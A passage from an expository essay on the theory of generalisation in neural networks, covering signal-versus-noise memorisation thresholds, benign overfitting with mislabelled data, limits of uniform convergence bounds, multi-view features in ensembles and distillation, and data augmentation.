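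Their argument compares the network with a fixed set of reference weights, W\*. If the signal grew first, W\* consists of the starting weights plus a large multiple of the signal. If the noise grew first, it consists of the starting weights plus large multiples of the training images' noise vectors. In either case W\* would fit the training set very well. In each step, the squared distance between the current weights and W\* falls by at least

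(2q − 1) × η × (current training loss) − ηε,

where ε is the small training loss that the engineer is aiming for. A squared distance can't fall below zero, so the training loss cannot stay high for long, and at some step it must drop below ε.

The same bound limits how far the slower coefficients can move. Since gᵢ is never greater than the loss on example i, bounding the total loss over the second stage also bounds the total of gᵢ over that stage. The slower coefficients are still near their starting scale, where φ′ is tiny, so this total is too small to move them far. They stay within twice the bound that the proof sets for them at the end of the first stage.

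The outcome of the first stage is permanent because once the network has either learned the signal or memorised the noise, it classifies every training image correctly and the loss on each becomes small. Gradient descent then has almost no gradient with which to learn the other. A network that has memorised the noise therefore learns little of the signal, even though the signal is still present in all n images.

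### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues' theorems apply when the dimension is very large, the starting weights and the steps are small, and n and m are at least some power of log d. For q = 3, the condition on the dimension is that d exceeds m⁴n⁴ up to logarithmic factors, which for 100 images already means more than 100 million numbers per patch. With probability at least 1 − 1/d, gradient descent then reaches the following state:

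| | n × SNR^q sufficiently above 1 | n × SNR^q sufficiently below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest signal coefficient | Constant size | Still near the scale of the random start |
| Noise coefficients | All still near the scale of the random start | Constant size for every training image, in at least one filter |
| Training loss | Below ε, for any chosen ε | Below ε, for any chosen ε |
| Test loss | At most 6ε + e^(−n²) | At least 0.1 |

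The training loss ends up equally low on both sides of the threshold. The term e^(−n²) accounts for the chance that a new noise vector lines up with a filter, which is negligible even for ten images.

Below the threshold, a fresh noise vector is almost perpendicular to all n noise vectors the filters were trained on, so the filters respond strongly to those n vectors and weakly to everything else, including the signal. Stopping early would not help, because the bound of 0.1 holds at every step of the run. Early in training, the network has memorised little, but it has not learned the signal either.

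A test loss of at least 0.1 does not by itself prove that the network misclassifies new images. The proof shows that the output is too small for a confident answer on at least half of new images, but a network that classified every new image correctly with outputs no greater than 1 would also have a test loss of at least 0.31. The network very probably does make mistakes, because its response to the longer noise vector tends to outweigh its response to the signal. For a version with q = 2, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* that standard gradient descent gets at least 24% of new images wrong when the signal is weak enough.

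The theorems also do not locate the threshold precisely, because neither applies in the band between their two conditions. Cao and colleagues draw this band as a thin strip. That is fair for showing how the boundary scales with n and SNR, since the conditions then differ only by logarithmic factors, but the band is wide in actual numbers. For q = 3, the proof as written guarantees that the network learns the signal only when n × SNR³ is more than 16,000 multiplied by two logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The opposite result is guaranteed only when n × SNR³ is below roughly 1/300, with similar corrections. Both of the worked cases above, at 12.5 and 0.1, fall in between. The calculation of the two times gives a good reason to expect the stated outcomes, but the theorems do not guarantee them.

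### Where simulations put the boundary

Simulations suggest that the real boundary is much closer to 1 than these constants. In *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network with q = 3 on 250 examples with 500 numbers per patch. The noise was about 20 times as long as the signal, so n × SNR³ was about 0.03. The network reached zero training error and failed on test data, as the theory predicts, although 500 dimensions is far fewer than the theorem requires.

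They compared it with a graph network, which first averages each example's patches with those of the examples linked to it. If linked examples mostly belong to the same class, the averaging keeps most of the signal and makes the noise vectors much shorter. In their simulation, this should in theory have multiplied n × SNR³ by about 12, to roughly 0.4, and the graph network made almost no test errors. So a value somewhat below 1 can be enough for low test error.

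Standard gradient descent can also fail when the value is somewhat above 1. It did so at n × SNR² of about 1.6 in the weak-signal simulation described earlier, which Huang, Han and colleagues ran with q = 2. It seems best to read "near 1" as "within a factor of several of 1, depending on the details". The evidence is stronger for how the threshold scales than for exactly where it lies. When Huang, Han and colleagues varied the SNR from 0.03 to 0.10 and the number of examples from 100 to 700, the region where gradient descent failed followed the predicted curve, with the critical SNR falling in proportion to 1/√n.

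### Learning the signal with hardly any memorisation

In this model, a network above the threshold hardly memorises anything, because the signal is enough to predict every label. Cao and colleagues call this outcome benign overfitting, a name that can mislead because it suggests that the network has memorised a good deal of noise and still predicts well on new data.

Feldman's memorisation score also changes at the threshold. Above the threshold, deleting one image and retraining should not change the network's answer for that image, because the other n − 1 images teach it the same signal. Every example's score is therefore close to zero. Below the threshold, a network trained without an image can do little better than guess its label, so with two classes the score is close to 0.5. The model therefore includes no case in which a network memorises heavily and still predicts new images well.

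This follows from the data, which contains no wrong labels or atypical examples. Cao and colleagues remark that adding randomly flipped labels would not change their main message. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) added them in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, which studies a network with the more common activation max(0, z). The threshold takes a different form for this network.

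### What else moves the threshold

The critical SNR rises sharply with the exponent q. With 100 images, it is about 0.1 for q = 2, 0.22 for q = 3 and 0.32 for q = 4. A higher power strengthens the feedback loop, and near the threshold this favours the noise, because the noise vectors are longer and start with larger inner products. Cao and colleagues' proof does not cover q = 2, which Huang, Han and colleagues analyse separately. In that case, the inner products grow exponentially at rates that do not depend on their starting values. The noise's larger starting values then have only a logarithmic effect, and the comparison between signal and noise depends on their squared lengths, which gives n × SNR². *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a condition of the same form for a quite different architecture trained on deliberately perturbed images.

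Whether a network learns the feature or memorises noise also depends on the training algorithm. Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) analyses a related model in which the feature vector is longer than the noise. Gradient descent, which responds mainly to the lengths of the vectors, learns the feature and memorises almost none of the noise. Adam responds to the number of non-zero entries in each vector, and on the same data it fits the noise and fails on new examples. The SNR alone is therefore not enough to predict the outcome for every algorithm.

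Huang, Han and colleagues change the algorithm in the opposite direction, to help the network learn the signal when n × SNR² is too small for ordinary gradient descent to do so. At every step they flip each training label with a small probability, 10% in their main simulation, and then take an ordinary gradient step using these labels. Each flip lasts only one step, so an image with a flipped label in one step will probably have its correct label in the next.

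At first the flipped labels make little difference, and the noise coefficients still grow faster than the signal. But once the network has fitted an image using its noise, a flipped label produces a large loss and a strong update in the reverse direction. The noise coefficients then hover around a constant level. The training loss cannot approach zero, and in the simulation it oscillated around 0.5. Huang, Han and colleagues prove that the signal coefficient meanwhile keeps growing until it dominates the output on new images, and that the test error becomes very small when d is much larger than n². Training has to run longer, because the signal still grows slowly.

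They also tried the method on photographs from part of CIFAR-10. They added noise of varying strength to the fine detail, then trained a standard image network with and without the random flips. The network trained with flips had higher test accuracy throughout, and its advantage grew as the noise became stronger.

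## How can so few examples be enough, even when some are mislabelled?

In Cao and colleagues' version of the two-patch model, a network that predicts well has memorised almost nothing. When some labels are wrong, however, a network must memorise noise to fit them, because the signal patch of a mislabelled image points to the class opposite its label. Kou and colleagues proved that a network can memorise the noise of every training image, fit all the wrong labels, and still make almost no avoidable errors on new images, even with far fewer training images than dimensions. This is possible because of how vectors add up in high dimensions, which a much simpler classifier can also show.

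### Averaging a hundred examples

Suppose each input is the sum of a signal and a noise vector, x = yμ + ξ, and the noise has standard deviation σₚ in every direction. We can build a classifier by multiplying each of the n training inputs by its label and averaging the results. It classifies a new input by the sign of the input's inner product with this average.

Multiplying each example by its label turns its signal yμ into μ, so averaging the examples leaves the signal intact. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and partly cancel. With n = 100, d = 100,000 and σₚ = 1, each noise vector has length about 316, but their average has length about 316/√100 = 31.6. If the signal has length 5.6, the averaged example is still mostly noise and points about 80 degrees away from μ.

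Such a poor estimate of μ can still be useful, because the noise in a new input is almost perpendicular to the estimate as well. The signal contributes |μ|² ≈ 32 to their inner product, always in the right direction. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32, so the classifier gets about 16% of new inputs wrong. Doubling the signal's length quadruples its contribution, because the signal is present in both the average and the new input. The random part hardly changes, so the error rate falls below one in 10,000.

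For a training input, the sum also includes a contribution from the input's own noise vector, which is part of the average. This contribution is 316²/100 ≈ 1,000, about thirty times as large as the signal's. The classifier therefore returns the recorded label for every training input, even when that label is wrong. If 10% of the labels are wrong, those examples contribute −μ to the average instead of μ, which leaves a signal of 0.8μ. This makes predictions on new inputs somewhat worse, but a slightly longer μ makes up for it.

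### The theorem for a ReLU network

Kou and colleagues proved that a trained network behaves in much the same way. They kept the two patches but flipped each label with probability p, in both the training and the test data, so the best possible test error is p. Their activation, max(0, z), is known as ReLU. With high probability, gradient descent brings the training loss as close to zero as desired, and the test error then depends on the size of n|μ|⁴ relative to σₚ⁴d:

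- If n|μ|⁴ ≥ C₁σₚ⁴d, the test error is at most p + exp(−n|μ|⁴ / (C₂σₚ⁴d)).
- If n|μ|⁴ ≤ C₃σₚ⁴d, the test error is at least p + 0.1.

C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed constants whose values the theorem does not give, with C₃ smaller than C₁. The network fits every training label in both cases, but the overfitting is benign in the first and harmful in the second.

The condition comes from comparing two quantities. One is the signal coefficient γ, which measures how strongly a filter has come to respond to μ. For ReLU, every active filter has slope 1, so larger inner products no longer grow faster. As before, all n images push γ, each in proportion to |μ|², while only one image pushes each noise coefficient, in proportion to σₚ²d. Kou and colleagues proved that γ therefore stays in a fixed proportion to the sum of the noise coefficients, up to constants, throughout training:

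γ ≈ |μ|² / (σₚ²d) × (sum of the noise coefficients).

By the time the network fits the training set, each noise coefficient is around 1, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the coefficients sum to about n. The learned signal is then about n|μ|²/(σₚ²d).

The other quantity is the accidental response to the noise in a new image. Each memorised noise vector overlaps with the new one by about 1/√d, with a random sign. If all n overlaps had the same sign they would add up to n/√d. Because the signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √(n/d). The signal outweighs this when

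n|μ|² / (σₚ²d) > √(n/d),

and squaring both sides gives n|μ|⁴ > σₚ⁴d. The random total is roughly Gaussian, so the chance that it overwhelms the signal falls exponentially with the square of the ratio between the two sides. That square is n|μ|⁴/(σₚ⁴d), the quantity in the theorem's exponent.

With 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions and all constants set to 1, the threshold is |μ| = 1,000^(1/4) ≈ 5.6. At that threshold, the noise is about 56 times as long as the signal. The learned signal and the accidental overlap each contribute about 0.03 to the network's response, while a training image's own noise contributes about 1.

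The corresponding limit in Cao and colleagues' model with q = 3 was about 4.6 times, because the signal in that model could outgrow the noise only early in training. In a ReLU network, the signal keeps growing alongside the noise, and it only has to exceed the small part of the memorised noise that happens to overlap with a new image.

Noise memorisation also differs from label memorisation in this case. The network memorises the noise of every training image to a similar degree, but a correctly labelled image has a memorisation score near 0. A mislabelled image has a score near 1, because a network trained without it would predict the correct label, not the recorded one.

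Kou and colleagues prove the lower bound by adding up the memorised noise vectors of one class and scaling the sum down to a vector v, at most 0.06σₚ long. Shifting a new noise vector by v barely changes its probability, but when the signal is weak, the shift changes the network's response by more than the signal's whole contribution. So for at least 22% of new noise vectors, the response to the noise outweighs the signal. The network gives an image with such noise the same answer whichever class it belongs to, and is therefore wrong half the time. This adds at least 11 percentage points to the error before label flips, and at least 10 afterwards if p is below about 4.5%.

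### Why the wrong labels do not take over

A mislabelled image pushes the signal coefficient down instead of up. If 10% of the labels are wrong and every image pushes equally hard, the coefficient still grows at 80% of its normal rate. But the mislabelled images might push harder than the others, because gradient descent responds most to the images that the network fits worst, and a network that has begun to learn the signal will fit the mislabelled ones worst. A few mislabelled images could then cancel out all the correctly labelled ones.

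Kou and colleagues proved that this imbalance corrects itself. A badly fitted image also pushes harder on its own noise coefficient, which raises the network's output for its recorded label until the image is fitted about as well as the others. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, so this hardly affects any other image. At every step, the strongest push from any image is at most a constant multiple of the weakest push. If p is small enough relative to that constant, the correctly labelled images together push harder than the mislabelled ones.

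In the paper's simulation with 20 training images (n), 100 dimensions (d), a signal of length 5 and 10% of labels flipped (p), the training loss went to zero and the test error settled at 10%, the best possible. The outputs for the worst-fitted and best-fitted images differed by no more than about 6. This balance is loose, because a gap of 6 can mean that one image has about 400 times as much influence on a training update as another. The result is also better than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem requires d to be larger than n², which is 400 here, and p to be small.

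### The same threshold without patches

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had already found the same exponent for a different network and different data. Their inputs are not divided into patches. The signal and the noise are added together, as in the averaging example, and an ordinary two-layer network of any width processes the whole input. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt after looking at the inputs, so long as the overall share is at most η. For noise with a standard deviation of about 1, the trained network fits every label and has a test error of at most

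η + 2 exp(−n|μ|⁴ / (Cd)).

Their activation is a smoothed version of leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs. The proof needs that smoothness, so it does not cover plain ReLU. Both arguments need d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor, and both rely on keeping the pushes from different images in balance, an idea that Frei and colleagues took from earlier work on linear classifiers.

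In Frei and colleagues' setting, the data limits learning. For Gaussian noise and randomly flipped labels, they cite a proof that no method can improve on their exponent by more than a constant factor, so n|μ|⁴/d measures how much information the data contains. In Kou and colleagues' model, the network and its training are the limit. The signal patch is exactly μ or −μ in every image, so a program that searched for a repeated patch could find it from two images.

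### What counts as few

Rearranging the condition gives the number of examples needed, again with constants set to 1:

n ≈ σₚ⁴d / |μ|⁴.

In 100,000 dimensions with σₚ = 1, a signal of length 10 needs about 10 examples, one of length 5.6 needs 100, and one of length 3 needs over 1,200. The theorem does not cover the last case, because n² is then far greater than d. Even the 100-example case meets the theorem's conditions only if we ignore their constants and logarithms.

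"Few" means few relative to the number of dimensions. For a signal of fixed length, the number of examples needed still grows in proportion to d. The signal also has to be stronger than the noise in its own direction. The noise vector has length 316, but this is spread over 100,000 directions, so the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of only 1, compared with the signal's length of 5.6. Anyone who knew the direction of μ could therefore classify Frei and colleagues' inputs almost without error. Finding that direction is harder, but all n examples help because they all carry the same pattern.

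The networks here start from random weights and learn only from the n examples. This differs from few-shot learning, where a model already trained on a huge dataset learns a new task from a handful of examples.

### Why standard bounds miss this

Most classical guarantees of a small generalisation gap rely on *uniform convergence*. A theorist picks a class of classifiers that contains whatever training might produce and proves that, for a typical training set, the training and test errors are close for every classifier in the class at once. After Zhang and colleagues' experiments with random labels, many theorists tried to rescue this approach by restricting the class to classifiers that gradient descent finds.

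Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even the tightest restriction can fail. Their example is a linear classifier on signal-and-noise data with no wrong labels. The signal occupies a few coordinates and has length 2/√n, while the noise occupies D further coordinates and has length √32, about 5.7. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, which adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This gives the averaging classifier without the division by n.

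For an input with label +1, the signal contributes 4 to the output. A training input's own noise contributes another 32, and the other noise vectors contribute a random amount of about 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when n = 100 and D = 100,000. The output is therefore about 36 on a training input and 4 ± 1 on a new one, and the classifier is almost always right on both.

If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set but keep the signals and labels, the classifier's output on each input becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets all of them wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for typical training sets, and the reversed set is one of them. It must also cover the classifier trained on the original set, since that is a typical result of training. This classifier has a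 test error near 0 and an error of 100% on the reversed set, so the bound on the gap between training and test error must be close to 1 or larger.

Letting such a bound ignore a small fraction of unlucky datasets doesn't help, because discarding up to a quarter of all datasets still leaves both the original and its reversal in many pairs. Keeping only classifiers with a tiny test error doesn't help either, because all the classifiers in the argument already have one.

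Nagarajan and Kolter found signs of the same problem in neural networks. They trained a two-layer ReLU network to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as they added data, yet it misclassified an entire dataset that they made by moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label. They also trained five-layer networks on n images of handwritten digits from MNIST, one image at a time. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two well-known bounds rose roughly as n^0.68. The bounds behaved better when each training step used a larger batch.

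### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

In the linear example, deleting the memorised part of the weights leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good generalisation bound. Nagarajan and Kolter objected that this bound does not explain why the *original* classifier predicts well.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, developed a more careful version of the idea. They accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained classifier, so they apply it to a simpler surrogate and separately bound the difference between the two. For linear regression with noisy labels, the surrogate is the model that the same procedure would have produced from noise-free labels. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, where inputs are strings of bits, the surrogate comes from redrawing some of the bits in each training input at random. Redrawing slightly more than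 log₂ n bits per input is enough for uniform convergence to work. This is a real but limited defence of the method, because someone still has to identify which part of the classifier is memorised detail and show separately that it does little harm. The signal-and-noise proofs carry out this step directly.

The original argument also had a gap. A useful guarantee only has to rule out classifiers that do well on the training set and badly on new data, but Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier does badly on the reversed dataset and well on new data. Their proof therefore applies only to two-sided bounds, as they acknowledge. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap under the slightly stronger assumption that the same bound has to work whichever direction the signal points in. Suppose, using the numbers above, that the true signal is −μ and a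 classifier was trained on data with the same noise but with signal μ. Its output on the −μ training set is about −4 + 32 = 28, so it fits every label. It still gets nearly all new inputs wrong, and a bound that covers both directions cannot rule it out.

Glasgow and colleagues also proved a positive result that does not use uniform convergence. The *margin* of a linear classifier is its smallest output in the correct direction on the training set, with the weights scaled to length 1. Above a certain signal-to-noise threshold, every classifier whose margin is close enough to the largest possible one has almost no test error, while some with half the largest margin fail completely. The margin can have to be very close to the largest. With 100 examples and a signal of length 5.6, treating the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, the largest possible margin is √(31.6² + 5.6²) ≈ 32.1. A classifier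 that ignored the signal would still reach 31.6, or 98% of it, so only a margin within the last 2% guarantees that the classifier uses the signal. In linear models, gradient descent moves towards the classifier with the largest margin, which is also a reason to study gradient descent itself. The result requires d to be only a constant multiple of n, a much weaker condition than d > n², and it extends to a two-layer network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve.

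### Shared structure is faster to learn

None of this says which part of the data a network fits first. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, answered that question for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no activation function. Such a network can represent only linear functions, but it learns them at uneven speeds. One can break down the relation between inputs and outputs in the training data into separate patterns, each with a strength s (a singular value, in the language of linear algebra). For a network with one hidden layer and suitably aligned starting weights, the time to learn half of a pattern is

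(τ / 2s) × ln(s/s₀ − 1),

where s₀ is the pattern's strength in the network at the start and τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Strong patterns come first.

A rule that many examples share produces a few strong patterns, while random outputs of the same overall size produce many weak ones. In a simplified case, a single pattern of strength 10 has the same total squared strength as 100 patterns of strength 1, but if s₀ = 0.001, the network takes about 7.5 times as long to learn the weak patterns. This explains why linear networks fit random labels more slowly than structured ones, an effect that other researchers had observed in ordinary deep networks. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains the intuition that a solution that applies to many examples gets more frequent and more consistent updates than one that applies to a single example.

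If the outputs contain both a shared rule and random noise, the network learns the rule first. The test error falls, then rises as the network starts to fit the noise. Lampinen and Ganguli saw the same stages in simulations of nonlinear networks, although those networks began to overfit earlier.

Gradient descent does not always learn shared structure before it memorises. Lampinen and Ganguli's training inputs all have the same length and are exactly perpendicular, and the noise is in the outputs. In Kou and colleagues' model the noise is in the inputs, and a long noise vector lets gradient descent quickly fit a single label. With 100 examples, each image's noise coefficient grows about thirty times as fast as the signal coefficient from the start. The network fits its training set mainly by memorising, and it predicts well because the memorised parts nearly cancel on new images.

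## What happens to useful features that only some examples carry?

In the models so far, every image of a class carries the same signal, but photographs of a class can show different features. Headlights, wheels or windows can each identify a car, and a photograph taken from the front may show no wheels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a data model with several features per class and proved that gradient descent may learn only one of them. The network then memorises the images that lack this feature, even though another feature, present in most of the training set, would have classified them correctly.

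They wanted to explain why *ensembles* work. An ensemble averages the outputs of several copies of a network, each trained on the same data from different random starting weights. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, ten copies of ResNet-34, a standard image network, had an average test accuracy of 71.66%, and their ensemble reached 76.85%. All ten fitted the training set almost perfectly, and their test accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points, so the ensemble was not making up for a few failed runs. The copies must have made different mistakes, although they differed only in their random seeds.

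### Two features for each class

Allen-Zhu and Li begin with a thought experiment. Features v₁ and v₂ belong to class 1, and v₃ and v₄ belong to class 2. In class 1, 80% of images show both v₁ and v₂, 10% show only v₁, and 10% show only v₂. Class 2 follows the same pattern with v₃ and v₄. The images that show both features of their class are *multi-view* examples, and the other 20% are *single-view*. Every image also contains one feature of the other class at a tenth of full strength, as when a car's headlight looks slightly like a cat's eye. All the labels are correct.

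Training on class 1 then goes as follows:

1. By chance, the random starting weights respond slightly more to one of the two features, say v₁, and the response to v₁ grows first.
2. The network now classifies every image with v₁ correctly. These are all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, or 90% of the class.
3. As in the earlier models, an image pushes the weights less as the network becomes more confident of its label, so the 90% almost stop influencing them.
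4. Only the 10% that show v₂ alone still push. There are too few of them to teach the network v₂, so it fits them through their noise.

The network ends with 100% training accuracy and about 90% test accuracy. It doesn't learn v₂, even though v₂ appears in 90% of the images in its class. Nearly all of those images also contain v₁, and they stop contributing to the gradient before the network has learned v₂.

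### How a small head start decides the outcome

The activation function in this model is a smoothed ReLU, which raises small inputs to a power q and is a straight line for large ones. Allen-Zhu and Li mainly use q = 4. Early in training, the inner product a between a filter and a feature therefore grows at a rate proportional to a³, and

a(t) = a₀ / √(1 − t/T),

where a₀ is the starting value and T is proportional to 1/a₀². This is the same feedback that made the signal and the noise compete in Cao and colleagues' model, but here two useful features compete with each other.

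Suppose the two features are equally strong and v₁ starts with a 10% larger inner product than v₂. By the time the response to v₁ becomes large, the response to v₂ is only 2.4 times its tiny starting value. The gradients then shrink, and the response to v₂ stays small.

A network can learn the weaker feature first if its random initialisation favours that feature. If v₂ appears 5% more strongly than v₁ in the images, its push is about 1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22 times as large. But v₁ still grows first if its starting inner product is more than √1.22 times as large as v₂'s, or about 10% larger. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the weaker feature has a non-negligible chance of being learned first, which is why different random seeds can lead to different features.

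### Test error for one network, an ensemble and a distilled network

The theorems cover the case of many classes with two features each. A single network learns only one of the two features for nearly every class, so it has not learned the only strong feature in about half of the single-view test images. It misclassifies these images because they also contain traces of features from other classes, and it responds to some of those.

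An ensemble fails on a single-view image only if all its members have missed the feature that image carries. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature first, and one network that has learned the feature is enough to make the averaged output correct, the error of L networks is about μ × 2^(−L). For ten networks this is roughly a thousandth of μ.

*Knowledge distillation* transfers this accuracy to a single network. The new network is trained to match the ensemble's outputs on the training images, such as "90% cat, 10% car", instead of the plain labels. In the thought experiment, the ensemble's scores for classes 1 and 2 on a multi-view image of class 1 are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. The 2 comes from v₁ and v₂, and the 0.1 comes from the trace of, say, v₄. A network that has learned only v₃ for class 2 would give that class a score of zero on this image. To match the ensemble, it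 has to learn v₄, even though it already classifies the image correctly. The extra information in the ensemble's outputs is known as "dark knowledge".

In *self-distillation*, a network learns to match another single network of the same design. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the first network keeps its own features and adds those of the other. If the two features of each class are about equally strong, the two networks have learned different features for about half the classes. After distillation, the first network still lacks a quarter of all features, which gives an error of about μ/4.

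| | Test error as a share of μ | Test error if μ = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.49 to 0.51 | 9.8% to 10.2% |
| Ensemble | At most 0.001 | At most 0.02% |
| Network distilled from the ensemble | At most 0.001 | At most 0.02% |
| Self-distilled network | At most 0.26 | At most 5.2% |

The last column is only an illustration, because the proof requires μ to shrink as the number of classes grows. With 5,000 images per class and μ = 20%, 500 images of each class would show only the missing feature, and a network might well learn it from them.

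### Ensembles of real image networks

Allen-Zhu and Li trained six sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-100. For ResNet-34, distilling the ensemble into a single network gave 73.74% accuracy, and self-distillation gave 73.14%. Distillation did better than self-distillation, as the theorems predict, but the sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. In theory, distillation should recover nearly all of the ensemble's advantage over a single network. It recovered 40% for ResNet-34 and 50% to 84% for the five wider networks. Self-distillation should recover about half, and it recovered 29% to 70%.

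A result from joint training also supports the multi-view account. Ten copies of ResNet-34 trained jointly, as one large network that outputs their average, reached 68.88% accuracy, which is lower than a single copy's. So the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. The multi-view mechanism would explain the lower accuracy, because jointly trained copies share a single loss, and once some of them have fitted an image, its gradient vanishes for all of them.

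The pattern differed for networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, which only combine features fixed by their random starting weights. For one such network on CIFAR-10, the best of ten copies scored 69.15%, the ensemble 73.29%, joint training 74.71% and distillation 68.82%. The ensemble seems to help because it has more fixed features to combine, and a single network cannot acquire the extra ones by distillation.

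Ensembles also did not help on artificial data without a multi-view structure. Allen-Zhu and Li drew inputs from Gaussian distributions or mixtures of them, and labelled them with small networks. In one case with a linear labelling rule, the best of ten single networks scored 80.3% and the ensemble 79.6%. Picking the best of ten slightly favours the single network, but across dozens of such datasets the ensemble hardly ever gave a clear gain.

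They looked for multiple views in photographs more directly by training new upper layers on only some of the channels output by an early block of a trained ResNet. For one network with 64 channels, using an eighth of them lowered the accuracy of a single network from 79.10% to 76.88%. An ensemble of eight such networks, together using all the channels, scored 82.24%, compared with 82.64% for eight networks that each used every channel. This shows that many images can be classified from different parts of the network's internal representation, but not that each class has a few distinct features of which a network learns one. Heat maps of ten ResNet-34 networks on photographs of cars fit that more specific claim better, since different networks relied on different parts of the car, but they cover only a handful of images.

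*Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) points out that Allen-Zhu and Li do not explain how to estimate which views a given network uses for a given image. It reports that networks whose predictions rest on more evidence are more accurate. This does not directly confirm Allen-Zhu and Li's account, because the paper defines views separately for each image and network, and states that they have no direct relation to features shared across a class. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) explains ensembles differently, arguing that averaging an ensemble is exactly Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. This explanation and Allen-Zhu and Li's could both be right, because a Bayesian justification for averaging leaves open whether the networks differ in the features they have learned.

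### Rare features that lose to noise

A feature can also go unlearned because few images contain it. Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, adapted the multi-view model to study this. In their example, most of the cows in a collection of photographs face right. A network may learn to recognise right-facing cows but memorise the few that face left.

In their model each image contains exactly one of K useful features, each of length 1, and a noise vector of length about σ. The features have different frequencies, and ρ is the frequency of a given one. Only the images with a feature help the network learn it, so the comparison of growth times from Cao and colleagues' model applies with n replaced by nρ, the number of training images that contain the feature. The network learns the feature before it memorises those images if

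nρ is well above σ^q,

and it memorises them if nρ is well below σ^q.

Suppose q = 3 and the noise vectors have length 5, so that σ^q = 125. If 980 of 1,000 training images contain the common feature and 20 contain the rare one, the network learns the common feature and memorises the 20 images. It does little better than guessing on new images with the rare feature. These make up 2% of the data, so the test error is about 1% or more. Whether the network learns the rare feature depends on the number of images that contain it, not their share of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 images, the same 2% would be 2,000 images, far more than 125, so the network would learn the feature.

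This kind of memorising lacks the benefit that Feldman described, where learning one example helps the network classify others of the same kind. The network memorises the label of a left-facing cow using noise that no other photograph shares, which doesn't help it classify the next left-facing cow.

*Data augmentation* means adding altered copies of the training images, for example by flipping or cropping them. In the cow example, adding a mirror image of every photograph gives 2,000 images, 1,000 facing each way, so both features are well above the threshold of 125. Augmentation doesn't make the noise easier to learn in the same way, because a flipped noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the original and the network has to memorise it separately. Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation the network fits its training set but learns only the common feature, and that with augmentation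 it learns all K features and has almost no test error.

The theorem describes the network when it first fits every training image with a clear margin. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that the network would learn the rare features with longer training, though they expect the gradients to be small by then. Their augmentation is also idealised, since it turns each feature exactly into the others. Flipping an image can reverse the direction a cow faces, but no flip or crop turns a headlight into a wheel.

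A linear classifier can do better on rare features. For the averaging classifier described earlier, a feature only needs a frequency above σ²/√(nd), because the memorised noise mostly cancels on new inputs. With σ = 5, n = 1,000 and d = 10 million, that is 0.025%, so one example out of 1,000 is enough. But if many background patches contain weak features of the wrong class, these add up and cause errors in any linear classifier. The network avoids this because its activation function makes such small inputs negligible.

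### Making a misleading feature harder to learn

Augmentation can also weaken a feature that the network should not use. Most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network may learn to detect the grass. Using a rough calculation, Shen and colleagues find that how fast the network learns such a feature depends on how much more often the feature appears in one class than in the other.

They tested this on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10. They added a fixed row of random pixels to a share of the training images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs, and left the test images clean. In one version, the row was at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs. Randomly shifting the row up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data improved test accuracy, even though its position still identified the class and the rest of the image was unchanged. This suggests the augmentation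 helped by making the row harder to learn, since it gave the network no new information about cats or dogs.

In another experiment they kept the training set at 50,000 images but replaced some of the original photographs with altered copies of the others. When at least half the images were originals, an altered copy raised accuracy almost as much as a new photograph. Most originals had at most one copy, which is probably too few to teach the network a general rule such as "position does not matter".

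More data of the common kind can even lower test accuracy. Shen and colleagues built artificial images of 15 pixels in which one pixel carried the class feature. They started with a training set in which the feature appeared equally often at every position, then added images with the feature always at the third pixel. Accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell unless the noise was very strong. This happened even though the network was convolutional, which should make it easier to recognise a feature wherever it appears.

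### Which pattern comes first depends on the learning rate

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the two features of a class play the same role, so which one a network learns depends on chance. When the patterns are of different kinds, it can depend on the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the gradient steps. Engineers usually start with a large learning rate and reduce it later, which is called annealing. A network trained with a small rate from the start has better training and test accuracy at first, but one trained with a large rate overtakes it soon after annealing. Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, explain this using a model with two types of pattern.

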